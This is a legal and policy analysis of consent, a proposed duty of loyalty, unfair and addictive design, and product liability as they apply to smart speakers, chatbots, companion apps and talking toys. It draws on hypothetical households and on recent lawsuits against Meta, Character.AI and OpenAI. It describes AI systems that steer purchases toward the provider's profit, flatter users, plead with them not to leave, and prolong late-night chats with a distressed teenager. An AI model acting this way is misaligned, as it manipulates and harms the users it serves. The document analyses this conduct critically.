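Unlike the plaintiffs in the Meta cases, many of the people around a smart speaker have no account of their own. In a hypothetical household, Maria buys a speaker and accepts the terms in its app. She has agreed to broad purposes, such as improving the service, but she cannot tell which recordings the company will keep or whether a person will listen to them.

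Her husband starts using the speaker that evening without seeing any terms. An American court might infer consent from his use of it. Under the GDPR, a company that relied on his consent would have trouble showing that it was specific and informed.

Their eight-year-old daughter asks the speaker for jokes. Maria can consent for her by setting up a child profile, but she cannot consent for a friend who comes to play. The provider may not know that a second child is talking, and it has no way to contact that child's parents.

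A guest called Tom then tells Maria about a medical test. One of his words resembles the wake word, so the speaker transmits part of the story. Tom has not agreed to be recorded, and he may not notice the light. If he later wants to delete the recording, he has to ask Maria to look for it and let her hear or read it. Bleicher and Landis describe a similar complaint about Granola, an AI note-taking program for meetings. Customers can opt out of having their data used to train its models, but meeting participants without an account cannot.

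A year later, a software update makes the speaker that Maria bought to play music remember conversations and use them to suggest products. She receives an email about the new policy but does not read it. If continued use counts as agreement, she has consented again, but nobody has told her husband, the friend's parents or Tom about the change. Her only way to refuse may be to stop using the speaker, which now controls her lights.

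The maker could partly solve some of these problems by adding a guest mode that stores nothing, or by processing more speech on the device. Recognising visitors automatically is less promising, because the speaker would have to analyse Tom's voice to detect that he is not a member of the family. That would mean collecting more sensitive data from someone who has not agreed to anything. The speaker could also ask everyone who enters the room for permission, but few households would tolerate that for long.

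Maria can mute the microphone or warn her guests, and defenders of the present system can fairly say that a few seconds of speech that nobody listens to do little harm. This is a good argument against adding more consent screens, but a weaker one for letting the company use the recording however it likes. Some legal scholars would restrict what companies may do with data whether or not anyone has clicked "accept".

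### What a duty of loyalty would require

A duty of loyalty is a legal duty to put the user's interest ahead of the provider's when the two conflict. Lawyers and trustees already owe such a duty to the people they serve. The law calls them fiduciaries, people who hold power over someone else's affairs and must not abuse it.

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, argued that large online services should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, much as doctors do their patients. A patient has to tell a doctor private things, cannot easily judge the doctor's work, and could be harmed if the doctor used the information against her. Balkin argued that people depend on large online services in a similar way, but he wanted the services' duties to be lighter than a doctor's. A company could still earn money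 from advertising, but it could not encourage people's trust and then use their data to harm or manipulate them.

In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose a legal duty for companies that people trust with their data. Such a company could not process the data, or design its technology, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. More specific rules would cover matters such as personalisation and attempts to influence users. The duty would apply even if the user had accepted terms that allowed the conduct, which is the main difference from notice and consent.

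Anthony Aguirre and co-authors propose a duty of loyalty specifically for AI assistants. As The Regulatory Review summarises their article, an assistant's provider profits from gathering data and may steer users towards purchases that benefit the company. Assistants would also have to disclose the "steps and data sources that led to particular recommendations or actions".

Suppose a woman tells her smart speaker to reorder dishwasher tablets without naming a brand. The shop that runs the assistant has three products in stock that clean equally well.

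| | Her usual brand | The shop's own brand | A brand that pays for suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $12.00 for 60 | $11.00 for 50 | $13.20 for 60 |
| Price per tablet | 20 cents | 22 cents | 22 cents |
| What the shop earns per pack | $1.00 | $3.50 | $3.00 |

If the assistant chooses the product that earns the shop most, it orders the shop's own brand. The pack looks cheaper, but the woman pays two cents more per tablet and gets a product she did not ask for. If the terms say the assistant may recommend the shop's own products, she has arguably consented to this. Under a duty of loyalty, the assistant should order her usual brand, which is cheaper per tablet and closest to what "reorder" means.

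An investigator could test the assistant by rerunning the request with the shop's earnings removed from the calculation. If the assistant then ordered the customer's usual brand instead of the shop's, it had originally favored the shop's profit at her expense. Only someone with access to the system could run this test. The disclosure that Aguirre and co-authors propose would help only if it included the shop's earnings among the reasons for the choice.

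A duty of loyalty still allows profit. If the shop's own tablets cost 15 cents each, suggesting them would serve both sides. Balkin's lighter version might allow the assistant to suggest the paying brand if it clearly said the suggestion was an advertisement. Richards and Hartzog's version would be harder to satisfy, particularly with a voice assistant that reads out a single suggestion. The duty also leaves open whose interests the assistant should serve if her husband prefers a brand without perfume.

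The duty would fairly clearly bar a companion app from sending the "one more thing" message that De Freitas and colleagues tested, which kept people chatting after they had said goodbye. A talking toy would have to put the child's interests before prolonging play. For a video feed, the duty would go further than European law, which requires an option without profiling, because the default feed would also have to serve the user's interests. But a judge would then have to decide how much entertainment is in someone's interest, and reasonable people disagree about that.

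Tom would still be in a weak position, because both versions base the duty on a relationship of trust and he has no relationship with the company. To protect him, legislators would have to extend the duty to everyone whose voice the device records.

### The objection from shareholders

Lina Khan and David Pozen gave the best-known criticism of the proposed duty in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Khan chaired the FTC when it later brought the Alexa case. Khan and Pozen pointed out that most large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors already owe loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. If a company earns more when users stay up watching its feed than when they go to bed, its directors cannot fully serve both users and shareholders.

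Khan and Pozen also rejected the comparison with doctors. A doctor may profit from an unnecessary test, but medicine does not depend on patients staying ill. When a service depends on targeted advertising, its ordinary business conflicts with its users' interests. If courts enforced the duty of loyalty strictly, they would outlaw that business model, and legislators who want to do that should say so openly. If courts enforced it leniently, the duty would add little to existing consumer law while making the companies look trustworthy. Khan and Pozen feared that the duty would also distract from stronger remedies, such as breaking up dominant companies or restricting how they make money.

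Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue profit within the law. A chemical company's directors cannot dump waste in a river to please shareholders, and a statute requiring loyalty to users would limit directors in the same way. American investment advisory firms already owe fiduciary duties to their clients, even when they have shareholders of their own. Balkin also regarded the duty as compatible with competition law.

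The reply largely answers the legal point, provided that a legislature creates the duty, but it does less to address the shop's incentives. The dishwasher-tablet shop would still earn $2.50 more from each disloyal order, and its managers would have a reason to interpret the duty narrowly wherever nobody could check. Clients of an investment adviser at least receive statements of their holdings and fees, but a person who orders tablets through a speaker receives no comparable record.

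In 2018, fifteen US senators introduced the Data Care Act, which would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online services, but Congress did not pass it. The EU's Data Governance Act requires companies that help individuals share their data with others to act in those individuals' best interest, but it does not apply to the provider of an assistant that chooses what someone buys.

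## Unfair practices and manipulative design

No legislature has yet imposed a general duty of loyalty on these services, but consumer law already prohibits some disloyal conduct. The United States and the EU both have general bans on unfair practices, which apply to almost any business that deals with consumers. These bans cover all five example services, whatever other legal category they belong to.

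### The legal tests

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they choose or do. Leaving out information can be as deceptive as making a false statement. If a company aims a practice at children, the FTC considers how a reasonable child would understand it.

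A practice can also be unfair without misleading anyone. The law sets three conditions:

1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Under the FTC's unfairness policy, a small harm to many people can be substantial, but emotional harm alone normally isn't enough, so the test works best when people lose money. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion after the FTC accused it of enrolling people in Prime without their consent and making it hard to cancel. An authority would find it harder to put a figure on the time people lose to a video feed.

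Each state has a similar statute, which its attorney general can enforce. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban, but many state laws set a penalty for each violation.

Under the general test in the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence (the skill and care people can reasonably expect from a trader) and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. The directive specifically prohibits misleading practices and aggressive ones, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence to restrict people's freedom of choice. It also blacklists some practices as always unfair, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. For those, an authority only has to prove that the practice took place.

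A practice can breach the directive without causing injury, but it must affect a "transactional decision". The European Commission's guidance includes the decision to continue using a service, so the directive can apply to free services even though the phrase originally suggested purchases. In March 2024, Italy's consumer authority fined TikTok €10 million, partly because its profiling kept showing potentially dangerous content to vulnerable users and encouraged them to use the app more.

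### Persuasion, deceptive design and addictive design

Persuasion openly tries to influence a choice while leaving people able to judge the offer for themselves. Deceptive designs, also called dark patterns, trick or pressure people into choices they would not otherwise make. Addictive design keeps people using a service longer than they intended, and can do so without misleading anyone. The European Commission's 2024 review of consumer law treated deceptive and addictive design as separate problems. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) gives false urgency claims as an example of a dark pattern and gambling-like features in video games as an example of addictive design.

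Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. A trailer with a "play" button would be ordinary persuasion, but autoplay removes the point where the viewer would have decided whether to continue. It hides nothing, so it is hard to call deceptive. It is also useful to someone who wants music to keep playing while they cook.

A flattering chatbot is harder to classify. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his plan to open a restaurant. Praise for a good menu tells him something useful, but if the chatbot calls a hopeless plan brilliant because its training rewarded replies that users liked, it misleads him about a decision that could cost him his savings. Engineers call this tendency sycophancy. If he returns every evening for more praise, the design may be addictive too. The provider may not have intended this, but neither the American tests nor the directive's general test requires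 intent.

An AI companion that pleads with its user to stay both deceives and pressures them. It implies that a program will suffer if they leave, just as they are trying to go.

| Design | Most promising legal argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay | Unfairness, if it causes substantial loss of sleep or time | Viewers can often switch it off, and many like it |
| Flattering chatbot | Deception about the quality of its advice | The provider warns users that the chatbot makes mistakes |
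| Pleading companion | Undue influence under the EU directive | Adults know it is software and can close the app |

Under the American unfairness test, the provider of a companion chatbot that pleads with users to stay would struggle to argue that the pleading benefits them, since in the farewell experiments enjoyment did not explain why people kept chatting. The provider could argue more convincingly that losing a minute or two is not a substantial injury.

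### Why the general law is slow

The general bans are the broadest tool available because they can cover services that legislators in 2005 did not foresee, such as companion apps. A provider cannot avoid them by removing a search function, as it might under Britain's Online Safety Act, or by having fewer than 45 million users.

The breadth of these rules makes them slow to enforce. Authorities have to notice a practice, obtain documents and show its likely effect on consumers, usually after people have been using the service for years. They do not have to prove that a particular person was misled, but they need evidence about how reasonable people respond, and the company holds much of it. A ruling or settlement then binds only that company. Defenders can fairly argue that this approach ties each intervention to evidence and leaves harmless designs alone.

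The cases against Meta show what the general law can achieve and how long it takes. According to the Platformer newsletter's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), 42 attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta in 2023, and the resulting settlement could cost the company up to $18 billion. The settlement came in August 2026, about three years later. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Meta also agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's competitors did not have to adopt these measures, although Meta urged them to.

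New Mexico took its own case against Meta to a jury, which imposed $375 million in penalties because the company had told the public its platforms were safe for children. In August, a judge ordered another $567 million in relief, bringing the total to $942 million.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under their states' consumer protection laws. All but Arizona's are Republicans. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states filed separately but share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe without good grounds, particularly to parents. The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and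 violence or failed to discourage them.

Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, uses Arizona's complaint as a guide to the legal theories. It alleges:

- deception through false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app-store age ratings
- deception by omission, because OpenAI hid its use of human-like behaviour and sycophancy to make users dependent
- unfairness in designing a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks
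- unfairness in offering unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice
- deception about weak security around its tests of AI agents, which led to hacking incidents that it concealed from consumers

False safety claims are probably the easiest of these to prove, because a court can compare what the company told the public with what its staff knew. But a ruling based only on such claims would give other companies a reason to promise less. A small company that never called its companion app safe would have little to fear from it. The theories about dependence and addictive design would do more to change how chatbots behave, but the states would have to show how those features affected users.

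Some states rely on additional laws. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) lists Nebraska's Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act among the statutes that OpenAI allegedly broke. Arkansas adds claims of negligence, public nuisance and defective design. Arkansas and Montana also accuse OpenAI of misusing minors' data. Iowa emphasizes older residents because harm to them can increase the penalties.

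The eight states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. That demand goes well beyond the usual aims of consumer law and may be harder to justify to a judge than a requirement to check users' ages.

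OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that it wanted industry-wide policies. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards around subjects such as suicide. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate that version, so a court may spend years judging a service that has since changed. However, the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. Platformer expects OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT's replies are protected speech and that the people harmed were already in crisis.

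No court appears to have ruled on the eight suits yet. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026), California sued OpenAI in November, also alleging deceptive safety claims. Zweifel-Keegan cites a report that, on the day the eight states sued, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Florida had filed the first state suit on 1 June. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) records that the state asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September and lists the case as under deliberation. Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The total would depend heavily on what counts as a violation. The maximum would be $500,000 if a court counted 50 misleading advertisements,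 but $1 billion if it counted 100,000 misled users.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the 2005 directive. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on it. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would keep the directive's substance and add a chapter of nearly twenty new duties. These would apply directly in every member state 12 months after the Act came into force.

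Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The similar ban in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms, which leaves out ChatGPT. The new ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, so it would cover companion apps and probably the app that parents use to set up a talking toy. It is less clear whether a conversation with the toy itself is an "online interface".

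With a blacklist, authorities would not have to prove the effect of ten specific practices. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. The list also includes repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Depending on the final wording, this might cover an AI companion that pleads with users to stay every time they say goodbye. The Commission could add practices to the list without new legislation, although the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects disputes over the limits of that power.

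Article 17 would require companies to let users switch off addictive features, meaning those designed to encourage compulsive use or that the company could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI as examples. The proposal also confirms that continuing to use a service can be a transactional decision, so a company could not defend a manipulative feature merely by showing that users paid nothing.

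The proposal also contains rules for AI agents that act on a person's behalf, such as a smart speaker that reorders dishwasher tablets. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the Act would adequately protect people who use such agents. The general rules would also remain relevant, since an agent could mislead its user by concealing a payment for choosing a particular brand.

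National authorities currently do most of the enforcement. Under the proposal, the Commission could itself investigate infringements across much of the EU and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. These powers also depend on a separate regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities, which the Commission proposed on the same day. In cross-border cases handled by national authorities, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. If a company had €1 billion in worldwide turnover, including €100 million in those countries, the Commission could fine it up to €60 million, while national authorities with a 4% limit could fine it up to €4 million. National authorities would probably still handle cases involving a companion app with users in only two or three countries.

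The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time, or about €30 for each person in the EU. The figure covers the whole proposal, including its rules on subscriptions and games, so it is of little use for estimating the effect on AI services alone. It also depends on the value assigned to an hour of unwanted scrolling.

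### Criticism of the proposal

Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the digital-rights group EDRi, welcomes the blacklist but argues that the off switch leaves too much work to users. Companies might hide it in confusing menus, as many did with the option to refuse cookies. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn off these features by default, but rejected the idea partly because it could disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted users to opt in. Those respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent all consumers.

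The choice of default probably matters a lot. Most participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had been using X's default feed. Some may have preferred it, but others may never have looked for the setting. If autoplay were off by default, people who like it could turn it on once, and people who have trouble stopping would not have to find the off switch while the next video was already playing. EDRi's argument is therefore stronger for features that mainly prolong use than for those, such as personalised recommendations, that many people would miss.

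Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that companies could cite the off switch to defend a feature that is already unlawful. The proposal would not automatically exempt such a feature from the ban on manipulation, but she wants legislators to clarify how the two rules interact.

The new test for vulnerable consumers would include a personal circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal objects to the high threshold because tiredness or loneliness can change how someone responds to commercial pressure. A recently bereaved man might qualify, but a woman who talks to her companion app late at night because she is bored and a little lonely probably would not. The general ban would still protect her, but an authority would have to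 judge the app's conduct by its likely effect on an average consumer.

Sibony and colleagues object that the Commission's power to update the blacklist covers only digital practices. They would extend that power to the whole list so that the law could keep up with unfair offline practices too. They also call the Act's title misleading, because it would govern ordinary shops as well.

*Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) argued before the proposal came out that manipulative and addictive designs are a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement. If this is right, a company that loses one tactic will look for another, and the general ban will matter more than any list of banned tactics. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others opposed a new law, telling the Commission that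 existing EU law already addressed these harms. The Italian fine gives their argument some support, but it also shows that one country can act while the same feed continues elsewhere.

### State laws on addictive feeds

Some US states have gone further than an off switch and prohibited certain designs for young people. In September 2026, California's governor signed a law banning social media platforms from using addictive features for users under 16 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

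California and New York both passed laws on "addictive feeds" in 2024. Broadly, these laws define such a feed as one that selects or orders posts using information about the user or their device, and they require a parent's consent before a platform can show it to a minor. A feed of the newest posts from accounts a teenager follows is generally allowed. California's law has faced a court challenge on free-speech grounds.

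Under this kind of rule, an authority does not have to show that a feed harmed anyone or distorted a decision. It can open an account as a fifteen-year-old and check whether the platform personalises the feed. But platforms have to work out who is under age, which may mean collecting more data about everyone. The definition can also be too broad, since it covers a feed that recommends mathematics lessons based on what a pupil has watched as well as one that recommends videos of quarrels.

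These laws cover short-video feeds but not ordinary chatbots, smart speakers or talking toys, which do not show users a feed of other people's posts. Montana's privacy law is broader. According to Zweifel-Keegan, it requires online services to get consent before using a design feature to significantly prolong a minor's use, and a parent must give that consent if the minor is a child. The state's case against OpenAI will test whether that rule covers a chatbot's flattery as well as a feed's infinite scroll.

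## Products and defects

One of Arkansas's claims against OpenAI, defective design, comes from product liability, the area of law that makes manufacturers pay when faulty goods injure people. Injured people or their families bring most of these cases, and they don't have to wait for a regulator or an attorney general to act.

### Why it matters whether software is a product

If a new hairdryer catches fire and burns its owner, she can usually claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. Under this rule, called strict liability, she has to show that the hairdryer was defective and that the defect burned her. If a hairdresser burns her, she normally has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The hairdryer also had to meet safety standards, and an authority can order a recall if it turns out to be dangerous, but services seldom face similar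 rules.

A software company therefore has good reason to call its software a service. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the prevailing theory in American law is that software is not a product. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of that law, defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", but it also includes other things, such as electricity, if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way. Millions of people receive the same companion app design, as they would with a hairdryer, but the company keeps running the app and every conversation is different, as with a service.

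### Design defects and missing warnings

Complaints about chatbots nearly always concern design defects rather than manufacturing defects. A loose wire in one hairdryer is a manufacturing defect, whereas overheating in every hairdryer of that model is a design defect.

In California, a product's design is defective if either the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way, or the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Many other states require the claimant to show that a safer design was feasible. A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger it knew or could have known about.

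Consider an invented case. Leo, who is 15, spends six weeks writing to a chatbot after midnight about feeling worthless. Whenever he says he is going to bed, it asks him another question about what is hurting him. He sleeps less and less, and a psychiatrist eventually treats him for severe depression. To win a strict liability claim, his parents would have to show that:

1. the chatbot is a product
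2. its way of prolonging conversations with distressed teenagers is a defect
3. this defect was a substantial factor in Leo's illness
4. the law compensates that kind of injury

The third point is likely to be the hardest. The chat logs would show how late Leo stayed up and what the chatbot wrote, but he may have turned to it because he was already depressed. The company could point to trouble at school or at home. As with the AI Act's ban on manipulation, the company would hold most of the data needed to settle the question.

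A safer design would need a filter that recognises distress, and much would depend on how the chatbot responds when the filter flags a conversation. Suppose teenagers hold a million conversations with it, of which 1,000 involve acute distress. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 900 conversations involving distress and 9,990 others, about eleven false alarms for every correct one. If the chatbot ended every flagged conversation, it would cut off thousands of teenagers who were not in distress, such as pupils asking about *Romeo and Juliet*, and leave those in the other 900 conversations without support. If it instead stopped asking follow-up questions, suggested contacting a trusted person and gave a helpline number, a false alarm would do little harm. Leo's parents could more easily defend this second design as a feasible alternative.

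They could also argue that the company should have warned them. That claim would fail if they already knew about the danger or if a warning would not have changed what they did.

### Garcia and Raine

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* produced the first major American ruling on these questions for a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell, killed himself. He had spent months talking with characters on the Character.AI app. The company argued that the app was a service. On 21 May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) allowed most of her claims to continue.

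Judge Anne Conway distinguished between the app's design and the ideas its characters expressed. Courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, and they have rejected product claims against video games on that basis. But Garcia also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product for claims about defects of this kind. She discussed a Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver blamed the driver's app for being distracting, which was a complaint about how the app worked rather than any idea it conveyed.

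Conway's distinction is easier to apply to a missing age check than to the way a chatbot talks. When Leo's chatbot asks another question at bedtime, the question is both a design feature and a piece of language. A company will argue that it is speech, a defence that Conway was not prepared to accept at that stage.

The judge also let Garcia pursue a claim against Google as the maker of a component. The complaint alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and supplied computing power the app needed to run. Merely publishing similar technology would not make Google liable. If other courts follow this reasoning, an injured user of a small companion app might also be able to seek damages from a large supplier.

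The judge ruled before any trial and had to assume that the claimant's allegations were true. The parties later settled on confidential terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death. The reasoning has still been influential. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the ruling as confirmation that courts are extending an approach based on function and design from social media to standalone AI systems.

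In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), alleges that ChatGPT became his confidant and then encouraged and helped him to take his own life. It claims that ChatGPT failed both of California's tests for defective design and that OpenAI gave no adequate warning about psychological dependence.

The Raines argue that a safer design already existed. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never ended a conversation or notified his parents. The company did automatically block requests for copyrighted material. The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI could have intervened, but it does not show that ending the conversation would have been the safest response to a boy in crisis.

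The complaint also uses OpenAI's own test results. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on handling self-harm requests in single-question tests but 73.5% in longer conversations. Showing that OpenAI knew how teenagers used ChatGPT but tested it mainly with single questions would help the Raines prove negligence as well.

OpenAI disputes the claims. According to *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026), the company says that Adam got around its safeguards and that it offers ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy. American courts generally don't let a seller use such a disclaimer to avoid strict liability for physical injury, so the disclaimer would be a stronger defence if ChatGPT were a service rather than a product. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With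 Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). No court appears to have decided the case yet.

### The Los Angeles verdict and the school districts

Lawsuits over social media have gone further. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains that her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because federal law protects platforms from liability for what other people post.

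The jury found that both companies had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. The verdict was therefore not a finding that a feed is a defective product. Courts disagree about whether social media is a product at all, as Conway noted in her ruling on Character.AI. In 2023, one California judge called Facebook "more akin to a service than a product", while a federal judge in the same state compared some features of social media to tangible goods. A negligence claim avoids the question, but the claimant has to prove that the company was careless.

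Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict in June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, so an appeals court could still reverse it. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". YouTube argued at the trial that it is not a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). In August, a federal appeals court allowed more than 3,000 similar pending claims to go ahead, according to The Straits Times' *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026).

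Schools that spend money on pupils' mental health problems have had less success in California's state courts. Four school districts, in California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island, sued social media companies for negligence and public nuisance (unreasonable interference with a right the public shares). School districts had used the nuisance theory successfully against sellers of vaping devices. Insurance Journal (2024) reported in June that Kuhl had ruled against the four districts because they don't experience addiction themselves and it doesn't physically injure them. In November 2026, an appeals court agreed that the districts could not pursue either claim (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

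The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) had taken a different view of public nuisance, calling it "a flexible mechanism to redress evolving means for causing harm" in a November 2024 ruling on claims under the laws of 19 states. The judge still dismissed the claims under four states' laws, including Rhode Island's, according to Debevoise's *California Judge Allows Public Nuisance Claims Against Social Media Companies* (2024). Whether a school can recover its costs therefore depends on which state's law applies and which court hears the case.

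### The new EU Product Liability Directive

The EU has largely settled by legislation what American courts are deciding case by case. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces a 1985 law and applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. A commercial service can be covered even if it is free. The maker is liable for a defect even if it was not careless.

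A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users, and any ability to keep learning after release. Under the old directive, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first marketed the product. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, within the manufacturer's control. This suits chatbots, which change often. For a chatbot already on the market before December 2026, a court may have to decide whether a later model is different enough to count as a new product.

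If Leo lived in Germany, his parents would first have to present enough evidence to make their claim plausible. The court could then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and internal reports, while protecting trade secrets. Several presumptions would also help them:

| What the court finds | What it presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
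| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm | The product was defective |
| It obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| It was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

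The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions. The presumption about safety rules will help claimants least where regulation is weakest. A general chatbot has few specific safety requirements to break, because the AI Act usually puts it in the disclosure tier. Leo's parents would probably rely on the last presumption, but would still need experts to show that the chatbot's design was a likely cause of his illness.

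The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of private data. Leo's depression would therefore count, but a person who lost an hour's sleep to a video feed would have no claim. Tom, the guest whose medical story the smart speaker recorded, would have no claim either, because a breach of privacy is not enough by itself. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses, such as that of the woman whose assistant chose overpriced dishwasher tablets.

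It is also unclear how far the directive applies to bad advice. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Under the new directive, information is also not a product. A chatbot company could argue that its answers are like the newspaper's advice. An injured user could reply that the software itself wrote the advice, and that software that produces dangerous advice is unsafe.

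In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law for these cases, the AI Liability Directive. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including some for losses outside product liability, such as discrimination. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and sometimes presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so national law still governs those claims. The withdrawal matters less for most chatbots, which are not high-risk and would not have been subject to the disclosure rules.

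### Product safety and talking toys

Compensation law in the EU now covers software, but laws that keep dangerous products off the market often still focus on physical objects. Section 1 of the UK's Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations to reduce the risks products present. The Act defines a product as "a tangible item that results from a method of production". A talking doll meets this definition, but a companion app with the same character and language model does not.

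| Service | US product liability | New EU directive | UK product-safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-speaker assistant | The speaker is a product; the assistant is arguable | Covered | The speaker is covered |
| Short-video feed | Courts disagree | The software is covered, but not the videos as such | Not covered |
| General chatbot | Arguable | Covered | Not covered |
| Companion app | A product for design claims in *Garcia* | Covered | Not covered |
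| Talking toy | The toy is a product; its words are arguable | Covered | The toy is covered |

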